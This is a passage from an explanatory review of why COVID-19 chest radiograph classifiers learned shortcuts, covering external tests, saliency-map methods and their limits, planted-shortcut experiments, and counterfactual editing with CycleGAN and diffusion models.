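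Equipment may also affect performance, but sometimes the cause of a failure cannot be determined. *JDCNet Uses Confidence Gated Privileged Modality Distillation* (2026) describes networks trained on BIMCV images of 510 patients and tested on 126 radiographs from MIDRC, an American multi-hospital collection. Every network performed at chance. The AUC was also at chance, so a badly placed cut-off does not explain the failure, but the paper states that the data "do not identify why" the networks failed.

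Zhang, Tie and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* that performance need not fall sharply on new patients and machines. They trained a set of five DenseNet-121 networks on radiographs from Henry Ford Health, a five-hospital group in Michigan. All the positive and negative images came from that group between March and September 2020, and every patient had a swab test within a week of the X-ray. The team used a separate network to remove images of infected patients with no visible signs of disease.

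| Test images | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Ford, the following month | 0.82 | 51% | 94% |
| BIMCV, Spain | 0.81 | 52% | 91% |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.82 | 50% | 95% |
| MIDRC | 0.79 | 45% | 92% |

The AUC hardly changed, even though Carestream made 53% of the training systems and Philips made 85% of those in Wisconsin. The cut-off was the same in every test. Removing infected patients with normal-looking lungs probably made the task easier and the hospitals more alike, so the figures likely overstate performance in an emergency department. They still make it harder to attribute the failures of earlier classifiers to equipment alone.

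A shortage of images is not enough to explain the drop either. Zhang, Tie and colleagues trained networks on only 100 patients, half of them infected, and the average AUCs on the four tests were between 0.70 and 0.73. The networks had already been trained on NIH radiographs, which may have helped, as it did for Haynes and colleagues. Still, a small dataset from one hospital group can produce a modest score that holds up at other hospitals, whereas the nearly perfect scores from much larger mixtures of public collections did not hold up.

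### Shortcuts without a fall

An external score that doesn't fall can also mislead, because two hospitals may share the same shortcut. Suppose both take antero-posterior X-rays of 80% of their infected patients and 30% of their uninfected ones, because infected patients are more often too ill to stand. A network that recognised only the direction of the X-rays would have an AUC of 0.75 at each hospital, so the external test would show no fall. At a third hospital that X-rayed everyone from the same direction, its AUC would be 0.50.

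Treatment can have the same effect. Pedersen and colleagues cite a pneumothorax classifier that did much better in patients with a chest drain. It would probably keep that advantage at other hospitals, because they use drains too. The steady results from Henry Ford Health are what one would expect from a classifier that detects lung disease, but practices common to many hospitals, such as X-raying the sickest patients in bed, could also have contributed.

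Testing on images from more external hospitals reduces this risk only if their imaging practices differ. A better check is to compare infected and uninfected patients imaged from the same view with the same equipment, as the Granada dataset allows, or to see whether sensitivity rises with the severity of visible disease.

Dhont and colleagues' more stable networks, those trained on BIMCV, kept much of their performance on COVIDx, but their saliency maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs. The team concluded that an external test alone might not be enough to show that a network relies on medically relevant signs.

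## What did saliency maps show the classifiers responding to?

Several teams made saliency maps of COVID-19 classifiers, and many of the maps highlighted lettering, image corners and other areas outside the lungs. But tests with planted shortcuts show that saliency maps can miss a shortcut the network uses and can also highlight one it does not use.

### How the maps are made

Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer of a CNN. Each filter in that layer produces a coarse grid of numbers that record how strongly it responds in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives every filter a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score, meaning how steeply the score would rise if the filter's response rose slightly. It then multiplies each grid by its filter's weight, adds the grids together and replaces negative totals with zero:

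L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

Here Aₖ(u, v) is the response of filter k at row u and column v, and αₖ is that filter's weight.

Suppose the last layer has only two filters and a grid of four cells. Filter 1 responds mainly to lettering and has a weight of 0.5. Filter 2 has a weight of −0.25, so its response lowers the COVID-19 score.

| Part of the image | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
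|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The map would be brightest at the top left, where the lettering is.

Many CNNs, including DenseNet-121, compute the class score by averaging each grid and adding up the averages with fixed weights. In these networks, the weighted sums total 3.5 here, which equals the score minus a constant. The map therefore rearranges evidence already in the score and is not a separate check on it, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* points out. The map is also coarse. In that study, DenseNet-121 reduced a 320-by-320-pixel radiograph to a 10-by-10 grid, so each cell covered a block 32 pixels wide.

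Integrated gradients works on single pixels. It starts from a baseline image, often a completely black one, and changes it in small steps until it becomes the radiograph. At each step it measures the gradient of the score for every pixel. The attribution of pixel i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient for pixel i along the way)

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness in the radiograph and bᵢ its brightness in the baseline. With enough steps, the attributions add up to the difference between the network's scores for the two images. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammograms, used 64 to 512 steps and aimed to bring the total within 5% of that difference.

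The choice of baseline affects the result, because a pixel that is black in both the X-ray and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on it being black. Healthy lungs are dark and laterality markers are usually white, so a black baseline can understate the influence of the lungs. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tried both a black baseline and one of average brightness, and kept whichever worked better on its training images.

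XRAI, the method Dhont and colleagues used, builds on integrated gradients. It divides the image into segments and ranks them by the attributions inside them. The user then displays the top 5%, 10% or 20%. The map always marks the chosen share of the image, even if the network responded evenly to all of it.

LIME and SHAP need no access to the network's internal layers. They divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, hide some of them and record how the score changes. LIME does this many times with random selections, then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score based on which patches are visible. A patch with a large weight had a large influence on the score.

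SHAP averages a patch's effect over different combinations of the other patches. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.9 when both a marker and a hazy lung are visible, 0.8 with only the marker, 0.3 with only the lung and 0.1 with neither. Revealing the marker adds 0.7 if the lung is hidden and 0.6 if it is visible, averaging 0.65. Revealing the lung adds 0.2 or 0.1, averaging 0.15. The two averages sum to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. Both methods hide parts of the image, so they share the weaknesses of any masking test.

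### Markers, corners and the diaphragm

According to the Allen School, the saliency maps in the Washington audit highlighted laterality markers, image corners and the diaphragm, sometimes along with the lungs and sometimes instead of them. Physics World also describes maps highlighting arrows and other text, and some highlighting the lungs. Neither account gives counts for each kind of map, so it is unclear how often the lungs stood out.

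Highlighting on the diaphragm is harder to interpret than highlighting on a letter or an arrow, because the diaphragm lies just below the lung bases and a blurry map could fail to separate the two. But the diaphragm's position on the film also depends on the patient's posture and how deeply they breathed in. The Allen School lists patient positioning among the shortcuts the team found.

López-Cabrera and colleagues describe an earlier network that identified with more than 95% accuracy which hospital a radiograph came from. Its activation map indicated that it had relied on text labels, so these labels can be enough to reveal an image's source.

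Zhang and colleagues tested two networks on one positive and one negative image from BIMCV and used LIME to highlight the five patches that contributed most to each prediction. On both images, the network trained on QaTa-COV19 responded to the marker and to areas outside the lungs, while the network trained on BIMCV responded mainly to areas inside the lungs. Both networks labelled the positive image correctly, but the QaTa-COV19 network also labelled the negative one positive.

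The marker was typical of BIMCV, which fits the earlier finding that the QaTa-COV19 network labelled every negative BIMCV image as positive. The compared maps used the same image and mapping method, so the difference between them probably comes from the networks. However, the comparison covers only two images, and Zhang and colleagues do not report testing whether erasing the marker changed the prediction.

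Dhont and colleagues made saliency maps for four network designs, each trained separately on COVIDx and BIMCV. For each dataset, their main figures show the top 10% of segments on two positive and two negative test images. These segments were often outside the lungs, including in places where text or symbols can appear, and often did not match COVID-19 lesions. López-Cabrera and colleagues reviewed other groups' maps and also found that the most influential regions tended to lie outside the lungs when a network received the whole image or a box around the lungs.

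Dhont and colleagues' networks had similar accuracy, but their saliency maps highlighted very different parts of the same radiograph. The networks may have learned different shortcuts, since a confounded dataset can contain several. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) gives an example from photographs of skin lesions. Two networks each had an AUC of 85%, but the saliency maps suggested that one relied on the dark corners of the photographs.

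Some of the disagreement may come from the maps, though. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* applied three methods to a single DenseNet-121 and measured how strongly each method's map was concentrated on the chest. The Grad-CAM and SHAP measurements correlated fairly well (0.66 to 0.79), but LIME's correlations with the other two were only 0.06 to 0.45. If methods can differ this much on one network, a difference between two networks' maps is weak evidence that the networks learned different things.

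### When the maps and the performance disagree

The networks that Dhont and colleagues trained on BIMCV also failed the visual check, but their performance dropped less on the other dataset than the COVIDx-trained networks' did. If the areas marked outside the lungs had been shortcuts found only in BIMCV, performance should have dropped further.

The networks may have used a shortcut that both datasets share, such as signs of the way ill patients are X-rayed. They may also have used the lungs, with a response too weak in any one segment to reach the top 10%. Or XRAI may have marked the wrong places. Neither the maps nor the performance figures show which explanation is right.

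For a more direct test on COVIDx, the team blacked out everything outside the lungs and retrained the networks. Performance hardly changed, so they concluded that the bias came from overall differences in pixel values and not from text or symbols. The experiment shows that the networks could score highly without the lettering outside the lungs. But the retrained networks were trained without that lettering, so the original ones may still have used it, as their maps suggested.

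COVID-Net performed only slightly better than guessing on BIMCV, even though its developers' own saliency maps had mostly marked the lungs. Dhont and colleagues cite this as a reason to require external tests. They did not make XRAI maps of COVID-Net, so it is unknown whether a different method or a larger set of images would have revealed a shortcut.

### When the lungs light up

Sadre and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for the ResNet-50 networks in their masking experiment. The maps typically marked the lungs when these were visible, but marked areas such as the stomach and arms when the lungs were missing, even though accuracy hardly changed. Sadre and colleagues wrote that what the maps highlight "may be arbitrary".

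The experiment does not fully support that claim, because a network retrained on images without lungs should produce a different map even if Grad-CAM works perfectly. The published examples are also selected cases in which all the networks gave the same answer.

The result undermines the usual argument that a classifier relies on the lungs if its saliency map highlights them. Anyone who saw only the maps of the complete radiographs could have wrongly concluded that the classification required the lungs.

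A saliency map shows which part of an image influenced a classifier, but not which property of that part mattered. If the positive archive had slightly higher contrast than the negative one, a network could detect the difference best where pale ribs cross dark lung, because the edges there are sharp. Grad-CAM would then highlight the lungs of every patient from the positive archive, including those with no visible disease, and the maps would look just like those of a network that had learned to recognise haze.

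Sourget and colleagues found this problem in photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the hollow at its centre. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. SHAP highlighted the disc, which seemed correct. But when the team enlarged the cut-out around the disc in images of one class only, a network trained on such cut-outs reached an AUC of 1.0. The network was evidently sensitive to the size of the visible area, so the highlighted disc could not show that the network was comparing the disc with the hollow, as doctors do.

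In chest radiographs, Sourget and colleagues' SHAP maps sometimes marked both the heart and a pacemaker when the network detected an enlarged heart. A pacemaker is easy to recognise on a map, but they warn that noise from a particular scanner would be much harder to find, because it affects the whole image and each map explains only one prediction.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested whether plausible maps accompany correct answers. It trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, on NIH radiographs to recognise common findings such as pneumonia. It then checked 303,768 decisions per network on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

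For each map, the study divided the share of saliency inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the saliency, the ratio is 1.6. For DenseNet-121's positive predictions, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the predictions were correct or false. A score based on this ratio separated correct positive predictions from false ones with an AUC of 0.484 on NIH images, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence separated them better at all three sites, and adding the map score to a warning system based on confidence raised its AUC by at most 0.011.

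Grad-CAM was also much less precise than radiologists. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of DenseNet-121's map fell inside the area marked by experts 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark the most representative point. When the study replaced the last layer's learned weights with random ones, the new maps had almost no correlation with the originals, so the originals still depended on what the network had learned.

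### Tests with planted shortcuts

The saliency maps of the published COVID-19 classifiers are hard to check because nobody knows for certain which features those classifiers used. Some researchers have therefore planted a shortcut in the training images, confirmed that the network uses it, and tested whether the maps reveal it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand and knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, for example, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and required more than 85% of them to switch to the tagged class. They also trained normal networks, without these additions, and required fewer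 than 10% of the images to switch.

They then compared four kinds of saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the planted feature, using a similarity score in which 1 means identical. For networks that used the tag on hand radiographs, the average scores were 0.65 to 0.81, so the maps did find the tag. But the scores were still 0.46 to 0.61 for normal networks shown the same tagged images, which means the maps often marked the tag when the network was not relying on it.

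The saliency methods did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even though the networks depended on it. This matters especially for COVID-19 datasets, where collections can differ in sharpness or contrast. Viewers can recognise a letter highlighted on a saliency map, but a highlight on a slightly blurred area looks like a response to the anatomy.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ran a similar test in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, using CheXpert radiographs and an enlarged heart as the diagnosis. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical stripes or a slanting obstruction to between 20% and 100% of the positive images. They scored each method by how much of the added feature fell within the top 10% of marked pixels, using only images whose predicted class changed when they added the feature.

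SHAP was very good at finding the tag but had trouble finding the stripes. The researchers suggest this is because a small tag is more likely to fit completely inside SHAP's patches. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels, both did poorly. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, found guided backpropagation the best at marking a known tag, but in their study it also raised the most false alarms on hand and knee radiographs. Sun and colleagues found that its scores were similar whether or not the network used the planted feature. A method that marks lettering regardless of its influence will do well at marking a known tag but badly at showing whether the network used it.

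These false alarms weaken a sensible rule from *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, which is to ignore a prediction when the saliency map is clearly off the lesion. The paper doesn't treat a map on the lesion as proof of sound reasoning either. An off-target map is a good reason for suspicion, but to show that the network uses a marker, someone has to change the marker and see whether the score changes, as the Washington team did with edited images.

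A map also can't mark something absent from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained on photographs of sheep with a red square in the corner. Its test images had no square, so a Grad-CAM map of a misclassified image could not reveal the cause. Similarly, a COVID-19 classifier that had learned to associate a certain letter with COVID-19 might miss an infected patient at a new hospital because the letter was missing, and the map would have no letter to highlight.

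Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the maps. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted shortcut, the median rating was 3 among participants who saw saliency maps and 4 among those who saw only predictions. Telling participants about possible shortcuts did not lower the median rating among those who saw maps. Radiologists might do better with radiographs, but they would also need to know what to look for.

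### A few maps or many

Janizek told the Allen School that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only when many are examined. If a shortcut stood out in one of every five maps, someone who examined four random maps would have a 41% chance of missing it. With 20 maps, the chance would be about 1%.

Which images are mapped matters as well as how many. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven mapping methods to a chest X-ray classifier and concluded that its predictions relied on relevant anatomy, not dataset-specific confounders. The maps came from confirmed positive cases, where disease and shortcut can both be present, so a network that uses either may give the right answer. False positives, like the negative image that Zhang and colleagues mapped, are more revealing because they contain no disease to detect.

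Examining enough maps by hand takes a lot of expert time, as *RoentMod* (2025) notes. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, automated part of the work. Their method, OSCAR, divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by saliency and combines the rankings over a whole test set. It does this for three networks:

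- the classifier under examination
- a similar classifier trained on data balanced for a suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex
- a network trained to predict that suspected shortcut directly.

The classifier has probably learned to use sex if its ranking resembles that of the network that predicts sex and the balanced classifier's ranking does not. Achara and colleagues tested this on CheXpert images, with fluid around the lungs as the diagnosis, and on brain scans and photographs of faces. The measured correlations varied with how strongly the suspected shortcut and the label were associated in the training data. The method does not require a person to recognise the shortcut on the image.

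*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that audits based on combined saliency maps may miss shortcuts that change position or appear in only some images. A laterality marker could do both, since hospitals place it in different corners and sometimes crop it out.

*Attri-Net* (2024) avoids the problem of explaining only single images by building an explanation of the whole model into the classifier. When its developers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to CheXpert images of enlarged hearts, the text became readable in the model's general picture of that condition. The method works only for classifiers designed this way, so it could not have been used to audit DarkCovidNet or COVID-Net.

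OSCAR can examine existing classifiers, but it would be hard to use with many of the COVID-19 datasets. To test for reliance on the source hospital, it needs a comparison network trained on data in which a similar proportion of each hospital's images are positive. No hospital in QaTa-COV19 supplied both positive and negative images, so nobody could train that network on the dataset.

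## What did generated and edited radiographs show?

A saliency map can highlight a letter on a radiograph that the classifier doesn't use, so the Washington team also changed the radiographs and checked whether the classifiers' outputs changed. They used generative networks to redraw whole images so that negative ones resembled positive ones and vice versa, and they swapped the text between pairs of images by hand.

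### How a network redraws a radiograph

The Allen School reports that the team used generative adversarial networks (GANs) but doesn't specify which design. A GAN has a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated images increasingly realistic.

CycleGAN, introduced by Zhu, Park and colleagues in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), learns to turn one kind of image into another from two unmatched sets. This matters for COVID-19 because nobody has pairs of X-rays showing the same patient on the same day with and without the disease. Early in the pandemic, *Synthesis of COVID-19 Chest X-rays using Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (2020) used CycleGAN to make 16,537 artificial COVID-19 images from normal radiographs and 4,758 from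 radiographs of other pneumonias.

CycleGAN trains four networks together. Applied to negative and positive radiographs, they are:

- **Generator G** turns a negative image into one that looks positive.
- **Generator F** turns a positive image into one that looks negative.
- **The positive discriminator** distinguishes real positives from G's output.
- **The negative discriminator** distinguishes real negatives from F's output.

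Fooling the discriminators is not enough, because G could turn every negative radiograph into the same convincing positive one, or into a convincing picture of somebody else. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which measures how well an image survives a round trip through both generators:

L(G, F) = average of ‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + average of ‖G(F(y)) − y‖

Here x is a negative image, y is a positive image, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Zhu and colleagues multiplied this loss by 10 and added it to the losses from the two discriminators.

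Suppose a radiograph has only three pixels, one each for the corner, the lung and the heart. The corner has a white marker (brightness 9) in every positive image and is black (0) in every negative one. The heart's brightness ranges from 4 to 6 in both sets. The table shows three things G could do to a negative image with the values (0, 2, 6).

| Change made by G | After G | After F | Cycle loss |
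|---|---|---|---|
| Add the marker | (9, 2, 6) | (0, 2, 6) | 0 |
| Add the marker and set every heart to 5 | (9, 2, 5) | (0, 2, 5) | 1 |
| Add the marker and replace each heart value h with 10 − h | (9, 2, 4) | (0, 2, 6) | 0 |

Each result could pass for a positive image. Setting every heart to 5 raises the cycle loss because F can't recover the original value. Changing the heart doesn't make the image look more positive and may raise the cycle loss, so G will tend to leave the heart alone and change what separates the two sets. This is only a tendency because, as the last row shows, a needless change doesn't raise the loss if F can reverse it exactly.

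The loss can also encourage invisible changes. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. The restored photographs had details, such as black dots on a white roof, where the map looked solid grey. The generator had encoded these details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 was enough to disrupt the restoration, as was ordinary JPEG compression.

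The same could happen with radiographs. If G erases the lettering on a negative image, F has to restore it, and a pattern hidden in the generated image would help. A classifier might then respond to the pattern instead of the visible change. Compressing the generated images and seeing whether they still fool the classifier would be one way to check. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes a way to prevent hidden patterns in images of cell nuclei by filtering out the finest detail before computing the cycle loss.

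### Feeding the altered images back to the classifiers

DeGrave told Physics World that the altered images "would typically fool those networks" into assigning them to the opposite class. Neither Physics World nor the Allen School reports how often this happened. The Allen School lists text markers and patient positioning among the features the classifiers relied on, but it doesn't separate what the generated images showed from what the saliency maps showed.

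Feeding the generated images back to the classifier was essential because a generator like those in CycleGAN learns how two sets of images differ without using the classifier. If the COVID-positive archive has a distinctive marker, higher contrast and more haze in the lungs, the generator may add all three. Its output can show how the archives differ, but not which differences the classifier uses.

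If a classifier changes its answer after a generator edits a radiograph, it must be responding to something the generator changed. DeGrave drew a slightly stronger conclusion, that the classifiers used the features the generators changed. The result only shows that they used at least one of those features, which could even be the haze. A classifier that relied entirely on lung disease should also change its answer when a generator adds convincing signs of disease.

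The team altered negative radiographs to look positive and positive ones to look negative, and the classifier mislabeled both. A tendency to label any artificial-looking image positive might explain the errors on altered negatives, but not those on altered positives.

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that generative methods explain one black box with another, so a feature in the altered image may come from the generator rather than the classifier's rule. Their alternative uses no generator. For an image labelled negative, it finds a similar image that the classifier labels positive, identifies the pixels sufficient for that label, and moves the pixels in a chosen part of the negative image towards those values until the label changes.

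This keeps the edit small and local. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin. But a search that continues until the label changes may find a weakness in the classifier that seldom matters in ordinary images. A generator trained only on the two archives is less likely to find such a weakness, because it isn't trained to change the classifier's label.

### Exchanging the text

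The Washington team isolated one feature, the written text on radiographs, by manually swapping it between the positive and negative images in each pair. Physics World reports that the classifiers' performance depended on these text markers but doesn't give the number of pairs or the size of the effect.

Suppose a classifier gives a negative radiograph a COVID-19 score of 0.2 with its original lettering and 0.7 with lettering pasted from a positive one. The patient, the lungs and the contrast of the film are the same in both versions, so the increase must come from the new lettering or a side effect of the edit, such as a visible seam around the pasted patch.

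A saliency map assigns parts of a classifier's score to regions of one unchanged image, so it doesn't compare scores before and after an edit. Swapping text between two images also avoids the blacked-out areas that masking tests create, since both images still have lettering afterwards.

Seams left by the cutting and pasting may still have affected the scores. Swapping text between two positive images from the same archive would be a useful control because it involves the same editing. If the scores hardly changed, seams could not explain a large change in the original test.

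Counting changed labels can understate a feature's effect. For example, a classifier might add 0.4 to an image's score for the positive archive's lettering and 0.3 for its contrast, and label the image positive above 0.5. Changing only the lettering on a negative image would raise its score from 0 to 0.4 without changing the label. A generator that changed both features would raise the score to 0.7 and reverse the label. The lettering adds 0.4 in both cases, so investigators should report changes in the score as well as in the label.

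A feature that can reverse a classifier's label may not explain most of its predictions. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 positive images, 30 of which contain distinctive lettering, and swapping the text reverses the label in 27 of them. The lettering has a strong effect on those images, but the other 73 correct labels need a different explanation. Dhont and colleagues' retraining test showed, for example, that COVIDx contained usable clues other than lettering.

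The published accounts therefore establish that text influenced the audited classifiers, without showing how many of their correct answers depended on it.

### Removing the disease and keeping the source

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) closely followed the audit's setup, but they removed the signs of COVID-19 and left the clues to the image's source in place. They then checked whether the classifier still labelled the image positive.

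RadEdit edits radiographs with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from images. The program adds noise to a radiograph, then removes the noise in small steps while following a text instruction. It also takes masks that specify where the image should change and where it must stay the same.

The team trained one classifier on positives from BIMCV and negatives from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston. They edited BIMCV positives inside the boxes that marked signs of COVID-19, using a phrase that radiologists write for a normal chest. After an automatic quality check, 2,774 edited images remained. A second classifier, trained on positives and negatives from BIMCV, was the control.

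They ran a similar test for pneumothorax, editing images to remove the disease but keep the chest drain. The real test set had only 16 images showing a drain without a pneumothorax, while editing produced more than 600. The table gives accuracies averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Training data | Real test images | Edited images, disease removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Classes from different hospitals | 99.1% | 5.5% |
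| COVID-19 | Both classes from BIMCV | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | Drains almost only in positives | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Another collection, with disease and drains outlined | 93.7% | 81.7% |

All the edited images should count as negative, so the mixed-source COVID-19 classifier's accuracy of 5.5% means that it still labelled about 2,620 of the 2,774 images positive. The control labelled only about 670 positive. If the edits had left plenty of visible disease, or added artefacts that resembled it, the control should have labelled many more images positive.

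This is the clearest result of its kind for COVID-19 radiographs, because it measures how often the classifier still labels an image positive after the marked disease is removed. It doesn't prove that the classifier ignored disease, since the imaginary network that used both a letter and haze would also keep labelling these images positive while the letter was still there. The experiment shows that marked disease was unnecessary for nearly all the positive labels, which is a flaw in a diagnostic tool.

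The control classifier's 74.4% combines positive and negative images, so it doesn't show how many of the edited images the control had labelled positive before the edits. Pérez-García and colleagues say that this classifier relies on real signs of disease. That is too confident, because the Washington team's networks that were trained on images from a single region also did worse on external data.

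The test doesn't identify which shortcut the classifier used. Everything outside the boxes was unchanged, so the classifier could have recognised BIMCV images from their lettering, the framing of the chest or the contrast of the film.

Pérez-García and colleagues also show that editing a radiograph without a mask can alter more than the disease. When they removed COVID-19 from a radiograph with LANCE, an editing method that follows a text instruction and uses no mask, the laterality markers changed and the contrast fell. If a classifier then changed its answer, nobody could tell whether the disease, the marker or the contrast was responsible.

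### Editing one region at a time

Newer editors have reduced this problem, though most of the work concerns findings other than COVID-19. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) run two versions of the denoising process from the same starting point. One has no instruction and follows the original radiograph, while the other makes the requested edit. At each of 50 steps, a learned map determines where the edited version replaces the other. After the last step, the program restores the original pixels outside the edited region.

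They tested it on 2,400 requests to add or remove one of six findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. An edit counted as valid if it made the requested change, made no unintended changes and looked sound.

| Editor | Valid edits | Edits with an unintended change |
|---|---|---|
| RadEdit, run again by Afaq and Raza | 82.7% | 7.0% |
| New editor without the final copying | 86.9% | 4.1% |
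| Final copying without the step-by-step mixing | 91.8% | 1.4% |
| Complete new editor | 93.5% | 0.8% |

Copying back the original pixels, the simplest part of the method, is enough to get most of the improvement over RadEdit. It also removes any hidden pattern outside the edited region, which is useful for an audit, though a pattern could remain inside that region. In a sample of 240 requests, two readers who did not know which editor had made each image found unintended changes in 1.7% of the new editor's images and 7.1% of RadEdit's.

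Afaq and Raza measured the editor's performance and did not use it to test a classifier for shortcuts, but their measurements help in judging the earlier COVID-19 result. If 7% of RadEdit's 2,774 images had unintended changes, about 190 would be affected, far too few to explain 2,620 positive labels. The true rate for those images could differ, because all the new requests used MIMIC-CXR radiographs.

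*RoentMod* tested classifiers on edited images but did not restrict the edits to a region. Its diffusion model added a finding to normal radiographs, and the researchers recorded how the classifiers' scores for other findings changed. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised the scores from Ark+, a foundation model, for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers concluded that all the tested classifiers probably used one disease as a shortcut for predicting another.

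Some of those increases may have been correct, because many of the edited images did show an enlarged heart. It appeared in 35 to 50% of the images for most requested findings, and in 92% when the request was for fluid in the lungs. The researchers acknowledge that editing specific regions could reduce these extra changes, and that differences too subtle for human readers could also affect the tests.

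A retraining experiment further supports the shortcut explanation. Training a classifier on edited radiographs as well as real ones made it less likely to raise its scores for unrelated findings. Its AUC for pneumonia on NIH images was 0.746, compared with 0.678 for an existing classifier trained only on real NIH images.

Editing only one region of a radiograph works for a letter or a patch of haze, but not for the patient's position, which affects the whole image. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the direction of the X-rays and the patient's age in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. Their method, RadCF, takes X-ray direction, age, sex and the presence of fluid around the lung as separate inputs, so a user can change one and hold the others fixed without drawing a mask. They report that its images can reveal shortcut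 learning in a classifier and help reduce it.

Editing one feature of a radiograph may change others, even when the inputs for those other features are held fixed. When RadCF changed the direction of the X-rays, a separate classifier recognised the new direction in 99.6% of images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but the original fluid status in only 72.6%. Some of the mismatches in fluid status may be the separate classifier's errors. Even so, if a COVID-19 classifier's output changed after such an edit, investigators would have to rule out a change in the apparent disease before attributing the result to the direction of the X-rays.

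## Do misleading cues remain inside the lung fields?

Cutting away everything except the lungs removes the lettering and the corners from a radiograph, but a network trained on what is left may still not be recognising disease. Lung tissue on an X-ray also carries traces of the machine that took the picture, the software that processed it and the patient's age, and any of these can match the label in a badly built dataset.

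### Training on the lungs alone

Dhont and colleagues used a U-Net to find the lungs, set every pixel outside them to zero, and retrained four of their networks. They did this on COVIDx, whose positives and negatives come from different collections, and on BIMCV, where both come from one image bank.

VGG19, trained on the COVIDx lungs, had a precision of 0.97 and a sensitivity of 0.80 on held-out COVIDx images, compared with 0.98 and 0.85 for whole images. On BIMCV, its precision fell to 0.61 and its sensitivity to 0.43. The table gives the accuracies of all four networks, calculated from precision and sensitivity as before.

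| Network | Trained on COVIDx lungs: COVIDx → BIMCV | Trained on BIMCV lungs: BIMCV → COVIDx |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89% → 58% | 67% → 68% |
| ResNet50 | 92% → 63% | 68% → 66% |
| InceptionV3 | 89% → 59% | 65% → 65% |
| DenseNet201 | 91% → 65% | 65% → 72% |

As with whole images, it is fairer to compare networks tested on the same dataset. On COVIDx, networks trained on COVIDx lungs were 89 to 92% accurate, compared with 65 to 72% for those trained on BIMCV lungs. Some of that gap may come from training on the same kinds of patients, but much of it probably comes from recognising which collection an image came from.

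Masking left the performance of the COVIDx networks roughly unchanged on COVIDx itself, but two of them improved on BIMCV. Dhont and colleagues nevertheless concluded that masking did not change the networks' performance. On BIMCV, ResNet50's sensitivity rose from 0.48 to 0.64, though with more false positives. DenseNet201's rose from 0.55 to 0.71, so it found 48 more of the 300 infected patients, with only about five more false positives. Its accuracy on BIMCV then equalled that of the DenseNet201 trained on BIMCV lungs. Restricting a network to the lungs may therefore have made it learn somewhat more about disease, while leaving it many other cues.

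### The case against overall intensity

Removing text and symbols had hardly affected the COVIDx scores, so Dhont and colleagues blamed differences in overall intensity, such as contrast and noise. Such differences are common. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, the publishers of public collections shrink their images and adjust the contrast in different ways, which leaves characteristic intensity patterns.

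Process of elimination can't show that intensity is the misleading cue, however, because the isolated lungs still have their shape, and they may contain wires or show more severe disease in one collection than in another. The team had also applied histogram equalisation to every image, which should have reduced differences in contrast.

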